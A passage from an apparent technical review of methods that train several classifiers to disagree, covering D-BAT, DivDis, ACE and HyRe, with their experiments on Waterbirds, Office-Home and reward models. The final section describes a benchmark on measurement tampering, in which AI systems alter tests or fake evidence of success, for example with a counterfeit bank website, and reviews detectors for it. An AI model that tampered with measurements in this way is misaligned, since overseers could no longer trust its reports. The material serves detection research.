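|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | cow | cow | camel | camel | 4 |
| Hypothesis 1 | cow | cow | cow | cow | 2 |
| Hypothesis 2 | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| Hypothesis 3 | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
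| Hypothesis 4 | camel | camel | camel | camel | 2 |
| Hypothesis 5 | camel | camel | cow | cow | 0 |
| Hypothesis 6 | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| Hypothesis 7 | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |

Any two of the seven disagree on at least two photographs, yet none labels more than two correctly. Hypothesis 5 is the background classifier.

For larger target sets, the proof uses the Hadamard code, a standard error-correcting code. When N is a power of two, the code contains 2N strings of N zeros and ones, and any two strings differ in at least half their positions. Each string is a possible labelling of the N images.

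If the true labelling is not one of these strings, we can change the set to include it. We pick one string, find the positions where it differs from the true labels, and flip those positions in every string. The chosen string now equals the true labelling. The flips don't change where any two strings differ, because at each position either both flip or neither does. The other 2N − 1 strings therefore still differ from the true labelling in at least half of their positions, so their accuracy is at most 50%. With 1,024 target images, there are 2,047 different and useless hypotheses. Benoit and colleagues prove a similar result for any prime number of classes.

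This is a worst case, and real training would be very unlikely to produce such a set. Networks learn some labellings much more readily than others, a tendency known as inductive bias. Disagreement alone does not lead to the intended hypothesis, so finding it depends on this bias.

### Natural hypotheses that are still wrong

The hypotheses that D-BAT and DivDis find follow patterns that networks learn readily. To measure this, Benoit and colleagues used a trained hypothesis to label images, trained two new networks on those labels from different random starts, and checked how often the two agreed on other images. If the labels follow a pattern that networks learn readily, the two should label the other images the same way.

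They tried this on a task that splits the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, with an artificial spurious feature. The new networks agreed on 83% of images when they learned from the true labels, and on 63% when the labels outside the source data were random. When they learned from labels given by the D-BAT and DivDis hypotheses, they agreed on 82% and 81%. But those hypotheses were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. The mix rate was 0.5, which should have been ideal for DivDis.

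On Waterbirds, the DivDis hypothesis had a worst-group accuracy of 28.9% with a ResNet-50 trained from scratch and 81.3% with one pretrained on ImageNet classification. For D-BAT, pretraining raised it from 25.3% to 59.1%. By the agreement test, the hypotheses were about equally natural with and without pretraining, so pretraining seems to have changed which pattern the networks found.

### Architecture and pretraining

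Benoit and colleagues then compared ten combinations of architecture and pretraining on the complete version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home. The table shows six. A ViT (vision transformer) processes an image as a series of patches. "Supervised" pretraining used ImageNet's labels, while the MoCo-v2, MAE and DINO methods pretrain on the images alone. The Waterbirds figures are worst-group accuracies.

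| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | D-BAT | DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, supervised | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
| ViT, supervised | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
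| ViT, MAE | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |
| ViT, DINO | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% | 55.5% | 61.6% | 10.3% |

For each method and dataset, the best network beat the second best by between 10 and 21 points. No network was best on both datasets. ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to which network would do best, since the MAE network had the highest ImageNet accuracy but was never the best on either dataset.

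Most of the variation on Office-Home has little to do with disagreement, because the accuracy of ordinary training ranged from about 5% to 76% depending on the network, and D-BAT's results mostly followed it. With the best network, DivDis was less accurate than ordinary training. The Waterbirds results are better evidence that how well disagreement works depends on the network. The ResNet and ViT with supervised pretraining did about equally well with ordinary training, but DivDis scored 70.5% with the ResNet and 22.7% with the ViT.

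Benoit and colleagues' best DivDis figure on Waterbirds is well below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported. Benoit and colleagues turned off DivDis's usual random augmentation of training images to make the comparison with D-BAT fair, and they used a different copy of the dataset. Either change could account for some of the gap.

### Two hypotheses or more

Training more hypotheses did not close the gap between networks. Benoit and colleagues took the second-best network for each method and dataset and increased the number of hypotheses from two to five. The table gives the accuracy of the best hypothesis.

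| Dataset and method | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

The D-BAT figure for Waterbirds stays the same because the later networks, at about 45%, were all worse than the second. This is expected, since with only two classes a third network has little room to disagree with the first two. But extra networks also added almost nothing on Office-Home, which has 65 classes.

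Using many more heads made DivDis worse. With 64 heads there are 2,016 pairs, and the loss averages over all of them, so each pair has very little influence. Early checks by Benoit and colleagues suggest that with more than about eight heads, training no longer reduces the disagreement loss properly. The researchers think penalising only the most similar pair might work better.

These results seem to conflict with Lee and colleagues' demonstration, in which 20 heads covered all the lines that fit the source points. But those heads were linear and could differ only in the angle of a line, while a deep network has far more ways to differ. Waterbirds also has just one known spurious feature, so no obvious feature is left for a third hypothesis to use. Two hypotheses are not always enough, though. On the collages of four images, which have four useful features, Lee and colleagues got better results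 from four heads than from two.

### Changing the unlabelled images reverses the best architecture

One experiment in Benoit and colleagues' paper uses a CIFAR-10 task that divides the ten classes into two groups of five. It uses two artificial labellings of the images, one especially easy for a simple fully connected network (an MLP) to learn and the other especially easy for a ResNet-18. The source data contains only the roughly 12,000 images on which both labellings match the true label, so with ordinary training each network tends to learn the labelling that is easier for it.

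They then ran D-BAT with two different sets of unlabelled images, keeping the source data the same.

| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's favourite is always wrong, ResNet's is wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet's favourite is always wrong, MLP's is wrong half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT succeeds when the first network's hypothesis is wrong on every unlabelled image, because the second network then finds the true labels by disagreeing everywhere. If the first hypothesis is wrong on only half of the images, disagreeing everywhere makes the second network wrong on the other half. The effective mix rate therefore depends on both the target data and the spurious feature the first network has learned. When Benoit and colleagues gradually changed one set of unlabelled images into the other, the MLP's advantage over the ResNet steadily shrank and then reversed.

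The ranking of a vision transformer and a ResNet-18 also reversed, though the change was smaller. The transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet-18 58.1% with one set of images, compared with 68.1% and 79.0% with the other.

These data are deliberately extreme. Benoit and colleagues compare the construction to an adversarial attack, and a real dataset would rarely match the inductive biases of two architectures so closely. The test images came from the same mixture as the unlabelled ones, so they changed too. The experiment covers only D-BAT, although the researchers expect DivDis to behave similarly. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the best network on one dataset will be the best on another.

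### ACE across mix rates

ACE needs only a lower bound on the mix rate, and Daniels and colleagues tested how well this works on six datasets with complete spurious correlations. The datasets were a version of the task with points in a square, two sets of paired images, and the complete versions of Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. They ran ACE with bounds of 0.1 and 0.5 at target mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They measured accuracy on both features, using test labels to choose which head to score on which feature, and compared the results with ordinary training.

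With a bound of 0.1, ACE beat every other method at a mix rate of 0.1, but its accuracy fell as the mix rate rose. With a bound of 0.5, ACE was the best method at mix rates of 0.5 and above, but did poorly at lower rates. DivDis peaked at a mix rate of 0.5 and D-BAT at a mix rate of 1, in line with Benoit and colleagues' results.

A bound of 0.5 was expected to fail at low mix rates, where it is too high. The bound of 0.1 did worse at high mix rates, even though it is still a valid lower bound there, probably because wrong pairs of heads can reach the same loss as the correct pair. If half of the target images are disputed and the bound is 0.1, two heads can reach a loss of zero by disagreeing on just a fifth of the disputed images, and they can be wrong about many of the rest.

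In practice, the bound has to be below the true mix rate but fairly close to it, so a very cautious guess is not enough.

It also helps to know what proportion of the disputed examples are of each kind, such as cows on sand and camels on grass. Selecting equal numbers of each kind worked better than ranking all the candidates together on the balanced datasets, but worse on the unbalanced ones. The choice made a large difference on some datasets, and the main comparison used the version of ACE that suited each dataset.

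D-BAT's median accuracy was low at every mix rate. Daniels and colleagues say this is probably because, in some of these datasets, neither feature was much easier than the other.

### Estimating the mix rate without labels

Daniels and colleagues propose a way to choose the bound from unlabelled data. The user trains ACE several times with different bounds and compares the loss on held-out source and target data. While the bound is below the true mix rate, there are enough disputed images to select, so the loss should stay about the same. Once the bound is too high, the loss rises. The user picks the highest bound that does not noticeably raise the loss.

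Tests of this on the four image datasets varied both the overall bound and the bound for the rarer kind of disagreement. The loss was a very strong indicator of the mix rate on the paired images and a moderately strong one on Waterbirds and CelebA.

The procedure still needs a rule for how large a rise in loss to accept. Daniels and colleagues accept losses within roughly the lowest fifth of the range, but they chose that threshold after looking at the true mix rates and the test accuracy. They call the threshold ad hoc and say it should be tested on other datasets. The method also takes many training runs.

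The same held-out loss is also useful for choosing other settings, such as when to stop training. For ACE, it tracked test accuracy almost perfectly. Loss on the source data alone was misleading, because the ACE models that fitted that data best tended to do worse on the test data.

A better threshold would also not ensure that the heads disagree about the intended feature. A low loss means that they disagree confidently on enough images. The loss would be just as low if they disagreed about brightness, but the estimated bound would then describe how many images are dark enough, not how many show an animal on an unusual background.

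### Disagreement about something irrelevant

Disagreement on irrelevant features can make a head less accurate than the shortcut. Suppose there are 100 target photographs with a mix rate of 0.1, so the background classifier is right on 90. The second head also follows the background, except that it reverses its answer in the ten darkest photographs, five on grass and five on sand. With a bound of 0.1, its ACE loss can be zero. If darkness has nothing to do with the animal, the background matches the animal in about nine of those ten photographs, so the reversal makes about nine answers wrong and corrects about one. The second head is then about 82% accurate on animals, compared with 90% for the background classifier.

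Daniels and colleagues list this as one of ACE's two basic limitations, along with its sensitivity to the bound. They expect the risk to be greater when the whole target set differs from the source set, for example because every target input is harder. Heads can then learn to disagree on inputs because they differ from the source data, even where the intended and spurious features agree. Pagliardini and colleagues give the same warning about D-BAT.

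The smooth losses used in training can also reward disagreement that doesn't appear in the final answers. Suppose one network gives a photograph probability 1 of being a cow, and a second gives "cow" 0.4, "camel" 0.3 and "horse" 0.3. D-BAT counts this as a 60% chance of disagreement, but both networks still answer "cow". *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (Marchant, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) studies this kind of gap when the aim is to maximise actual disagreement on target data while keeping the answers on source data the same.

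Two closely related losses can provably fail to maximise disagreement even when training minimises them perfectly, and D-BAT's loss has no guarantee against this either. A proposed replacement loss does have such a guarantee. In tests of how far a trained model can disagree with a given one, it found more disagreement than earlier losses in almost 80% of cases. The extra disagreement does not help to find the intended feature if it is about a different one, such as brightness.

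To discourage irrelevant disagreement, Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the distance between the network's internal features for source and target images. This would make it harder for a head to distinguish photographs taken with the new camera. But a cow on sand also looks unlike anything in the source data, and the penalty might hide that difference too. Pagliardini and colleagues raise a similar objection to methods that make two sets of images indistinguishable. A classifier that labels both a crane and a porcupine "crane" treats them alike but misclassifies the porcupine.

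Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the DivDis and D-BAT losses according to an estimate of the mix rate, or giving each hypothesis a different architecture and pretraining. They tested neither idea, but the second would at least make the hypotheses less likely to all share one network's inductive biases.

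## What can be done with several hypotheses once they are trained?

The four main options are to select one hypothesis, give some more weight than others, average them all equally, or treat their disagreement as a warning. Selection and reweighting usually need a few labels from the target data, but the other two options do not.

| Use | Target labels needed | If no member is right |
|---|---|---|
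| Selection | A few, or someone who can recognise the intended feature | Returns the least bad member |
| Reweighting | A few | Cannot go beyond the range of the members' predictions |
| Averaging | None | Can be right only if the members' errors favour different wrong classes |
| Warning | None | Works if the members disagree, fails if they share the error |

### Selection by labelling disputed images

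DivDis trains its heads and then chooses one of them, a step called disambiguation. Lee and colleagues usually do this by active querying. For each target image, they add up the differences in predictions between every pair of heads. They then label the images with the highest totals and keep the head that classifies the most of them correctly.

Suppose an animal head gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cow on sand, and a background head gives it 0.1. The difference is 0.8, so the photograph is worth labelling. For a cow on grass, both heads give 0.9, so a label would not help choose between them.

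The alternative is to label target images at random. One can collect these labels before training because the choice of images does not depend on the heads, but the heads will agree on many of the images. On the paired digits and vehicles, random labelling took about 32 labels, while one actively chosen label was enough.

Lee and colleagues also prove how many random labels are always enough. Let N be the number of heads, Δ the difference in error rate between the best head and the second best, and δ the acceptable chance of picking the wrong one. A sufficient number of labels is

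m = 2 × ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an error rate measured on m random images is likely to be from the true rate. If every head's measured rate is within Δ/2 of its true rate, the best head still has the lowest measured rate. The chance that a given head falls outside this range is at most 2 × exp(−mΔ²/2). Multiplying by N bounds the chance that any head does, and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula.

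If one head classifies the animal perfectly and the other classifies the background perfectly, the accuracy gap Δ equals the mix rate, because the background head is wrong on exactly the images where the two heads disagree. This example accepts a 5% chance of choosing the wrong head.

| Mix rate | Labels by the bound | Random labels for a 95% chance of including a disputed image | Active labels |
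|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 36 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 877 | 29 | 1 |

The bound is much higher than the numbers this pair needs because it allows for heads that make any kind of mistake. It depends far more on the gap than on the number of heads. At a mix rate of 0.5, going from two heads to twenty raises the bound only from 36 to 54.

The choice of head can matter even when the gap in error rates is small. At a mix rate of 0.1, the background head's error rate is only ten points higher than the animal head's, but the background head misclassifies every cow on sand.

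Using one active label to choose between two heads can lead to the wrong choice if neither head is perfect. With two classes, exactly one of the heads is right on any image where their answers differ. If the better head is right on 80% of those images, labeling one of them at random identifies the better head 80% of the time. Labeling three and choosing the head that is right on the majority raises this to 90%, and passing 95% takes seven labels.

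Labels chosen by active querying show which head is better, but not how accurate it is. If both heads give every cow on sand the same wrong label, active querying never selects those photographs. Labelling a few random examples as well would help reveal this failure. These examples should come from where the classifier will be used, since Teney and colleagues found that the best classifier for one hospital was often not the best for another.

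### Selection by inspection

A person can sometimes choose a head without any target labels. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that most influenced a prediction, on labelled images that paired digits with vehicles. The two heads gave the same answers, but one relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle. Anyone who knew that the label referred to the vehicle could pick the second head from a single image.

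Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison with existing datasets that mark where each object is. Either way, someone has to know what the intended feature looks like. The maps also show only which parts of an image a head relies on, so they would not distinguish a head that uses a digit's shape from one that uses its colour.

### HyRe: giving better heads more weight

Selection discards every head but one, even when a handful of labels cannot reliably identify the best. Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, keep all the heads and weight them by how well they fit a few target examples. Two of these researchers also developed DivDis. They call the new method HyRe, and the weight of head k is

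wₖ = exp(−Lₖ) / sum over all heads j of exp(−Lⱼ)

For classification, Lₖ is the number of target examples that head k gets wrong, so each extra mistake divides a head's relative weight by about 2.7. The final prediction is the weighted average of the heads' predictions. The calculation is quick because it does not change the network.

Suppose there is one animal head and one background head. After one labelled photograph of a cow on sand, the animal head has 73% of the weight, and after three it has 95%. If there are 99 background heads, the animal head starts with 1% of the weight and has more than half only after five such photographs.

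Lee and colleagues tested HyRe mainly on reward models, which score a language model's answers by how much people would like them. People want different things from an answer, so several heads can fit the same training data while reflecting different preferences. The researchers attached 100 heads to a model with 2 billion parameters, which added only 0.03% to its size.

HyRe has no disagreement loss, and its heads differ because a fixed, randomly initialised network adds its output to each one. Its results are therefore about how to use a varied set of heads, not whether to train them to disagree.

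RewardBench measures how often a reward model prefers the better of two answers. The table gives overall accuracy, and the number of labelled examples is per dataset.

| Version | 2 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| Heads weighted equally | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 example | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 examples | 88.5% | 94.7% |
| HyRe, 10 examples | 89.7% | 95.0% |
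| Best weights according to test labels | 93.1% | 97.2% |

The gains are small. With the smaller model, using one example gave worse results than weighting the heads equally, and it took five examples to match the original reward model. The last row, which uses oracle selection, shows that the heads contained much more useful variety than could be identified from ten examples.

HyRe worked better when it counted mistakes than when it used cross-entropy. On one dataset, ten examples raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% with mistake counts, but only to 62.3% with cross-entropy. This is probably because cross-entropy has no upper limit. A head that gives an example's label a probability of 0.001 loses 99.9% of its relative weight from that example alone, which is a serious problem if the label is wrong.

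Lee and colleagues also sharpened the weights so that nearly all the weight went to a single head. Extra examples then helped little, which suggests that, at least for reward models, reweighting the heads makes better use of a few labels than selecting one.

The examples have to represent the target task. On a set of mathematics problems, HyRe was 72.6% accurate when all its examples came from a different dataset, but 98.9% when a tenth of them were mathematical.

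HyRe can only mix the heads it has. If every head gives "cow" a probability between 0.1 and 0.3 for a cow on sand, no weighting can produce a probability above 0.3. Lee and colleagues tested HyRe on four benchmarks, including satellite images and wildlife photographs, where the test data differed from the training data in ways other than people's preferences. It did no better than equal weighting, and they suspect that the heads could not express the required behaviour.

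Another test used separate human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. With equal weights, the heads matched 50.9% of the harmlessness judgements. HyRe raised this to 57.7%, while fine-tuning the model on harmlessness raised it to 73.3%. But the fine-tuned model matched only 32.1% of the helpfulness judgements, compared with 64.2% for HyRe. Reweighting therefore improved harmlessness much less than fine-tuning did, but it preserved more of the model's existing performance on helpfulness.

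### Adapting several copies without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained network using only the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. The usual approach changes a small set of weights in the normalisation layers to make the network's predictions more confident. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that this goal is underspecified, because many different predictions can be made confident.

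Five runs of one such method, DeYO, on heavily blurred images differed only in the random seed. Their final entropy, which measures how unsure the predictions are, was almost the same, between 0.241 and 0.249, but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Confidence therefore cannot be used to decide which adapted network to trust.

Shamsi and colleagues have no labels for choosing a single model, so they adapt several copies at once and average their predictions. They add a loss term that pushes the copies to differ, and they tried three versions of it, based on predictions, weights and input gradients.

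Averaging alone provided more than half of the accuracy gain in one test, where a vision transformer adapted to corrupted images one at a time. A single adapted network was 60.6% accurate, and a plain average of several adapted copies was 62.2% accurate. Adding terms that push the copies apart raised accuracy to between 62.9% and 63.4%.

Averaging fails when all the copies go wrong together. In a test where the mix of classes changed over time, a ResNet-50 was 33.6% accurate on foggy images before adaptation. Adapting one copy with DeYO reduced this to 1.0%, and averaging several copies gave 1.4%. Pushing the copies' input gradients apart raised accuracy to 15.8%, still less than half the accuracy without adaptation.

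### Can errors from different spurious features cancel?

An ensemble's average prediction can be right even when every member's prediction is wrong. *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with three kinds of animal. In the training photographs, dogs have black fur and stand on floors, cows have dotted fur and stand on grass, and camels have brown fur and stand on sand. Two classifiers both partly use the animal's shape, but one also relies on the background and the other on the fur. The test photograph shows a dog with brown fur on grass.

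| Classifier | Dog | Cow | Camel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Shape and fur | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The first classifier predicts "cow" and the second predicts "camel", but their average predicts "dog" because both classifiers contribute evidence from the animal's shape, while the misleading evidence is split between two classes.

Averaging can correct an example that every member misclassifies only if there are at least three classes. With two classes, as in Waterbirds, members that all misclassify a photograph all score the same wrong class above the right one, so their average does too.

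Averaging two members can still help with two classes if one is right by a wide margin and the other is wrong by a narrow one. Suppose each member counts votes from two reliable features and three spurious ones, and at test time each spurious feature is independently right half the time. A member is wrong if all three of its spurious features are wrong, which happens 12.5% of the time. If the two members use entirely different features, their average combines four reliable votes and six spurious ones. It is wrong only if all six spurious features are wrong, which happens 1.6% of the time, and it is tied another 9.4% of the time.

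The benefit of averaging members depends on their using different spurious features. Lin and colleagues tested this by surrounding handwritten digits with 32 patches, each with a colour that matched the digit perfectly in the training data. They trained two small networks from different random starts, with no disagreement loss. When each patch had a 70% chance of taking a random colour at test time, the networks were 71.1% and 71.8% accurate, and averaging them raised accuracy to 78.6%. When all 32 patches showed the same colour, both networks learned that single spurious feature, and averaging gained almost nothing.

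As in deep ensembles generally, random starts produced variety only when no single feature dominated. When one feature does dominate, training for disagreement could supply the missing variety, but it aims for a pair of classifiers that is poorly suited to averaging. According to Lin and colleagues' theory, averaging can hurt when one member uses reliable features and the other uses none, as with a good animal classifier and a pure background classifier.

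Unequal confidence also disrupts the cancellation. If the background classifier's scores in the dog example are three times as large, the averages become 0.8 for dog, 0.9 for cow and 0.3 for camel, so the answer is "cow".

Lin and colleagues found this problem in WiSE-FT, a method that averages a pretrained image classifier's weights from before and after fine-tuning. On five sets of unusual test images, the pretrained version was 58.1% accurate on average, the fine-tuned version 53.8% and the combination 63.0%. The combination correctly classified many images that both versions got wrong. But the fine-tuned version was badly overconfident. On one set, its average confidence was over 70% while its accuracy was 37%. Fine-tuning with techniques that limit its confidence raised the combination's accuracy to 64.9%.

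These results only indirectly support the idea that errors cancel, because WiSE-FT averages weights rather than predictions. Averaging weights can also change some answers by accident, so Lin and colleagues subtract the cases where both versions were right and the combination was wrong, which make up about 0.5% of images in each set.

The theory describes average accuracy when spurious features change at random. It does not guarantee accuracy on a group of images whose spurious features are all associated with the same wrong class, so a better average does not imply better worst-group accuracy.

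### Disagreement as a warning

If several hypotheses fit the source data but disagree about a new input, the labels do not determine the answer, and the system can ask a person or decline to answer. The hypotheses do not need to be right for this to work. However, if they all rely on the background, they will all confidently classify a cow on sand as a camel, with no disagreement to signal the error.

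The agree-disagree heads in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (August 2026) are meant to produce such warnings efficiently. They are attached to spiking networks that classify satellite images by land use. Spiking networks pass on brief pulses instead of continuous values, which can save energy on suitable hardware. Each frozen backbone has five heads, which learn to disagree only on blurred images. The researchers chose blur because, of the distortions they tried, it made independently trained networks most uncertain while preserving the broad layout of a scene.

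The next table shows how well the classifiers' low confidence identified images from UCM, a different collection of aerial photographs. AUC is the chance that a classifier is less confident about an unfamiliar image than a familiar one. "Missed" is the share of unfamiliar images that a classifier accepts when it is set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Classifier | Backbones | Spikformer: AUC | Missed | ResNet19: AUC | Missed |
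|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 89.5% | 43.7% | 89.0% | 44.3% |
| Heads trained to disagree | 1 | 94.8% | 23.4% | 89.9% | 39.2% |
| Deep ensemble | 5 | 94.8% | 23.7% | 91.8% | 33.6% |
| Heads with ordinary training | 3 | 95.1% | 22.3% | 91.3% | 34.3% |
| Heads trained to disagree | 3 | 97.1% | 14.8% | 92.1% | 32.0% |

The fairest comparison is between the last two rows, which differ only in the disagreement loss. The loss clearly helped the Spikformer and slightly helped the ResNet19, while accuracy on familiar images barely changed. Three backbones with five heads each needed about 38% fewer parameters than five full networks.

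Results were less consistent when the warning signal was disagreement between members instead of low confidence. In one test, the unfamiliar images included types of scene that overlapped with the training classes. The ResNet19 heads trained to disagree missed 39.5% of these images, compared with 36.0% for ordinary heads and 31.2% for the deep ensemble.

Disagreement can also help decide whether a robot is ready for use. In *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation*, Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues (2025) train several networks to predict how well a robot will do, and encourage their predictions to differ in simulations with altered physics. If the networks disagree too much on a small set of recordings from the real setting, training continues with a wider range of simulations. The robot starts work only once the disagreement falls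 below a threshold, so it does not have to be tested in the real setting first.

### Putting a limit on the error

Disagreement can also give an upper limit on a classifier's error rate on unlabelled target data. The method trains a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the first on source data and disagree with it on target data. The disagreement discrepancy is the two classifiers' rate of disagreement on target data minus their rate on source data.

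The true labelling is itself a possible critic. Its disagreement with a classifier is simply that classifier's error rate, so its discrepancy is the target error minus the source error. If no critic has a larger discrepancy than the best one found in training, then

target error ≤ source error + largest discrepancy found

Suppose a classifier is wrong on 2% of source images, and the best critic disagrees with it on 1% of source images and 31% of target images. Ignoring the full bound's correction for the limited number of samples, the target error is at most 2 + (31 − 1) = 32%.

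This works even for a very bad classifier, but only if training finds a strong enough critic. If training stops at a critic that disagrees with the classifier on only 15% of target images, the formula gives a limit of 16%, which could be well below the true error.

Marchant and colleagues showed in December 2025 that common training losses can cause this problem. Actual disagreement is all or nothing, so it provides no gradient to train on, and these losses replace it with smooth substitutes called surrogates. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it perfectly also maximises the actual disagreement discrepancy. Marchant and colleagues proved two surrogates inconsistent, but these fail only when there are more than two classes.

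Suppose the classes are cow, camel and horse, and the first classifier answers "cow" for a certain kind of photograph. This kind is 0.8 times as common in the source data as in the target data. The best critic gives a different answer, because it gains more disagreement on the target data than it loses in agreement on the source data. For these photographs, one of the two surrogates comes to

loss = −0.8 × ln p(cow) − ½ × ln p(camel) − ½ × ln p(horse)

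The critic's training loss is lowest when it gives "cow" a probability of 0.44 and the other two classes 0.28 each, so a perfectly trained critic still predicts "cow". The critic only has to give one of the other classes the highest probability to disagree, but the surrogate rewards it for spreading probability over both.

The problem disappears with two classes, because all the remaining probability goes to the only other class. It also disappears for inputs that never occur in the source data, such as a cow on sand when animal and background are completely correlated, because nothing rewards the critic for answering "cow". The inconsistency matters most when source and target data overlap.

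Marchant and colleagues propose replacing the disagreement part of the loss with −ln(1 − p(cow)), and offer a proof that the result is consistent for any number of classes. That guarantee appears too strong. The new loss depends only on p(cow), so a probability of 0.44 for "cow" and 0.28 for each of the other two classes also minimises it, and the critic can still predict "cow". The new loss allows the critic to put the remaining 0.56 on "camel", which the old one discouraged, but does not require it.

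The new loss nevertheless worked better in practice. One test used it to detect harmful changes in heart disease data, with five levels of severity as the classes. The method raises an alarm if a critic can disagree with the existing classifier much more on new patients than it could on patients like those in the source data. The new loss raised the AUC for detecting a harmful change from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten new patients, and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20.

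The new loss also made the limits on error more reliable, though not fully. When the method was set to allow only a small chance of the true error exceeding the limit, both losses exceeded that chance.

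## Does trained disagreement help in overseeing language models?

Training heads to disagree has helped with one oversight problem, detecting when an AI system has faked evidence of its own success. In tests on small models, ACE did better than simple baselines but not as well as a method with access to more information. There is much less evidence for reward models. Researchers often combine several reward models but rarely train them to differ, and the combined models tend to share errors.

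### Labels exist only where people can check

Suppose a developer rewards an AI system for writing code that passes a set of tests. The system might learn to write correct code or to alter the tests so that they pass. A person can read a simple program and confirm that it passes because it is correct, but if the program is too complicated to check, the test results are the only evidence.

People can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases they can rule out tampering with the measurements. The hypotheses "the outcome is good" and "the measurements show a good outcome" therefore fit all the labels equally well.

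Choosing between the hypotheses is also harder than with photographs. A few labelled target images are enough to tell a head that classifies by the bird from one that classifies by the background, but when overseeing language models, the target examples are the ones nobody can label reliably.

### The measurement tampering benchmark

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets with this structure. In "Diamond in a Vault", each example is a short Python program. A vault starts with a diamond inside, and then a "protector" and a "robber" run code that may move, replace or disguise its contents. Three measurements check whether the vault contains something as shiny as a diamond, whether it contains something as hard as one, and whether its printed description includes the word "Diamond". The second check still passes if the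 robber swaps the diamond for an equally hard rock, and the third still passes if code overwrites the description to include "Diamond".

In "Generated Stories", GPT-4 wrote stories about an AI system that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. In some stories the system plans to earn the money, and in others it plans to fool an auditor, for example with a counterfeit bank website. GPT-4 also supplied the measurements by predicting what the auditor would learn from the bank's website, a phone call to the bank and the transaction records.

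Each dataset has a trusted part, where the measurements always match the true outcome, and an untrusted part, where they may not. The trusted vault programs use only 29 simple types of action, none of which can lead to successful tampering. The untrusted programs add 76 more types. An untrusted example whose measurements are all positive may be a real positive (the diamond is there) or a fake positive (the diamond is gone). A detector's score is its AUC for separating real positives from fake ones.

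Probes are small classifiers that read a network's internal features. On the stories, probes trained only on labels from the trusted part did worse than chance, ranking fake positives above real ones more often than not. This may be because Roger and colleagues deliberately included untrusted stories in which the system really makes its profit, but through hacking, identity theft or forgery, which sound a lot like tampering.

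The most successful method on the stories was a probe for evidence of tampering. It relies on clumsy tampering attempts that fool only one or two of the three measurements. After fine-tuning a language model to predict the measurements, Roger and colleagues trained a probe on its features to distinguish untrusted examples with conflicting measurements from trusted examples. When all the measurements are positive but the probe detects signs of tampering, the example is probably a fake positive.

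### ACE with a one-sided loss

Daniels and colleagues applied ACE by treating the trusted examples as source data and the untrusted ones as unlabelled target data. They ignored the untrusted measurements. Both heads learn the trusted labels, and ACE then trains them to disagree on some of the untrusted examples.

With photographs, ACE looks for disagreements in both directions. Here it needs only one, because an AI system has no reason to fake a bad result when the outcome is good. One head therefore represents the measurements and the other the outcome, and the target loss is

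loss = λ × average over the k selected examples of [ −ln p₁(good) − ln p₂(bad) ]

where p₁ comes from the measurement head and p₂ from the outcome head. As before, ACE selects the k examples on which the heads are most likely to disagree in this way.

The one-sided loss also determines which head to use. On Waterbirds, finding out which head learned the birds requires extra information. Here, the outcome head is the one that training pushes towards "bad" wherever the two disagree, so no untrusted labels are needed. This depends on tampering going in only one direction, which is nearly but not completely true of the benchmark, because some of the stories include another party who tries to make a successful system look like a failure.

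### Results on the vault and the stories

Daniels and colleagues used the language models CodeGen-350M (about 350 million parameters) for the vault programs and Pythia-1B (about 1 billion) for the stories. They averaged the results over eight random seeds.

The probe for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, with an AUC of 0.985 on the vault programs and 0.961 on the stories. There were two baselines: a probe trained only on trusted examples, and the model's prediction of whether all the measurements would be positive. ACE came within 0.01 of the best AUC on the vault programs and was well ahead of the baselines on the stories. DivDis also beat the baselines on both datasets but was behind ACE, especially on the stories.

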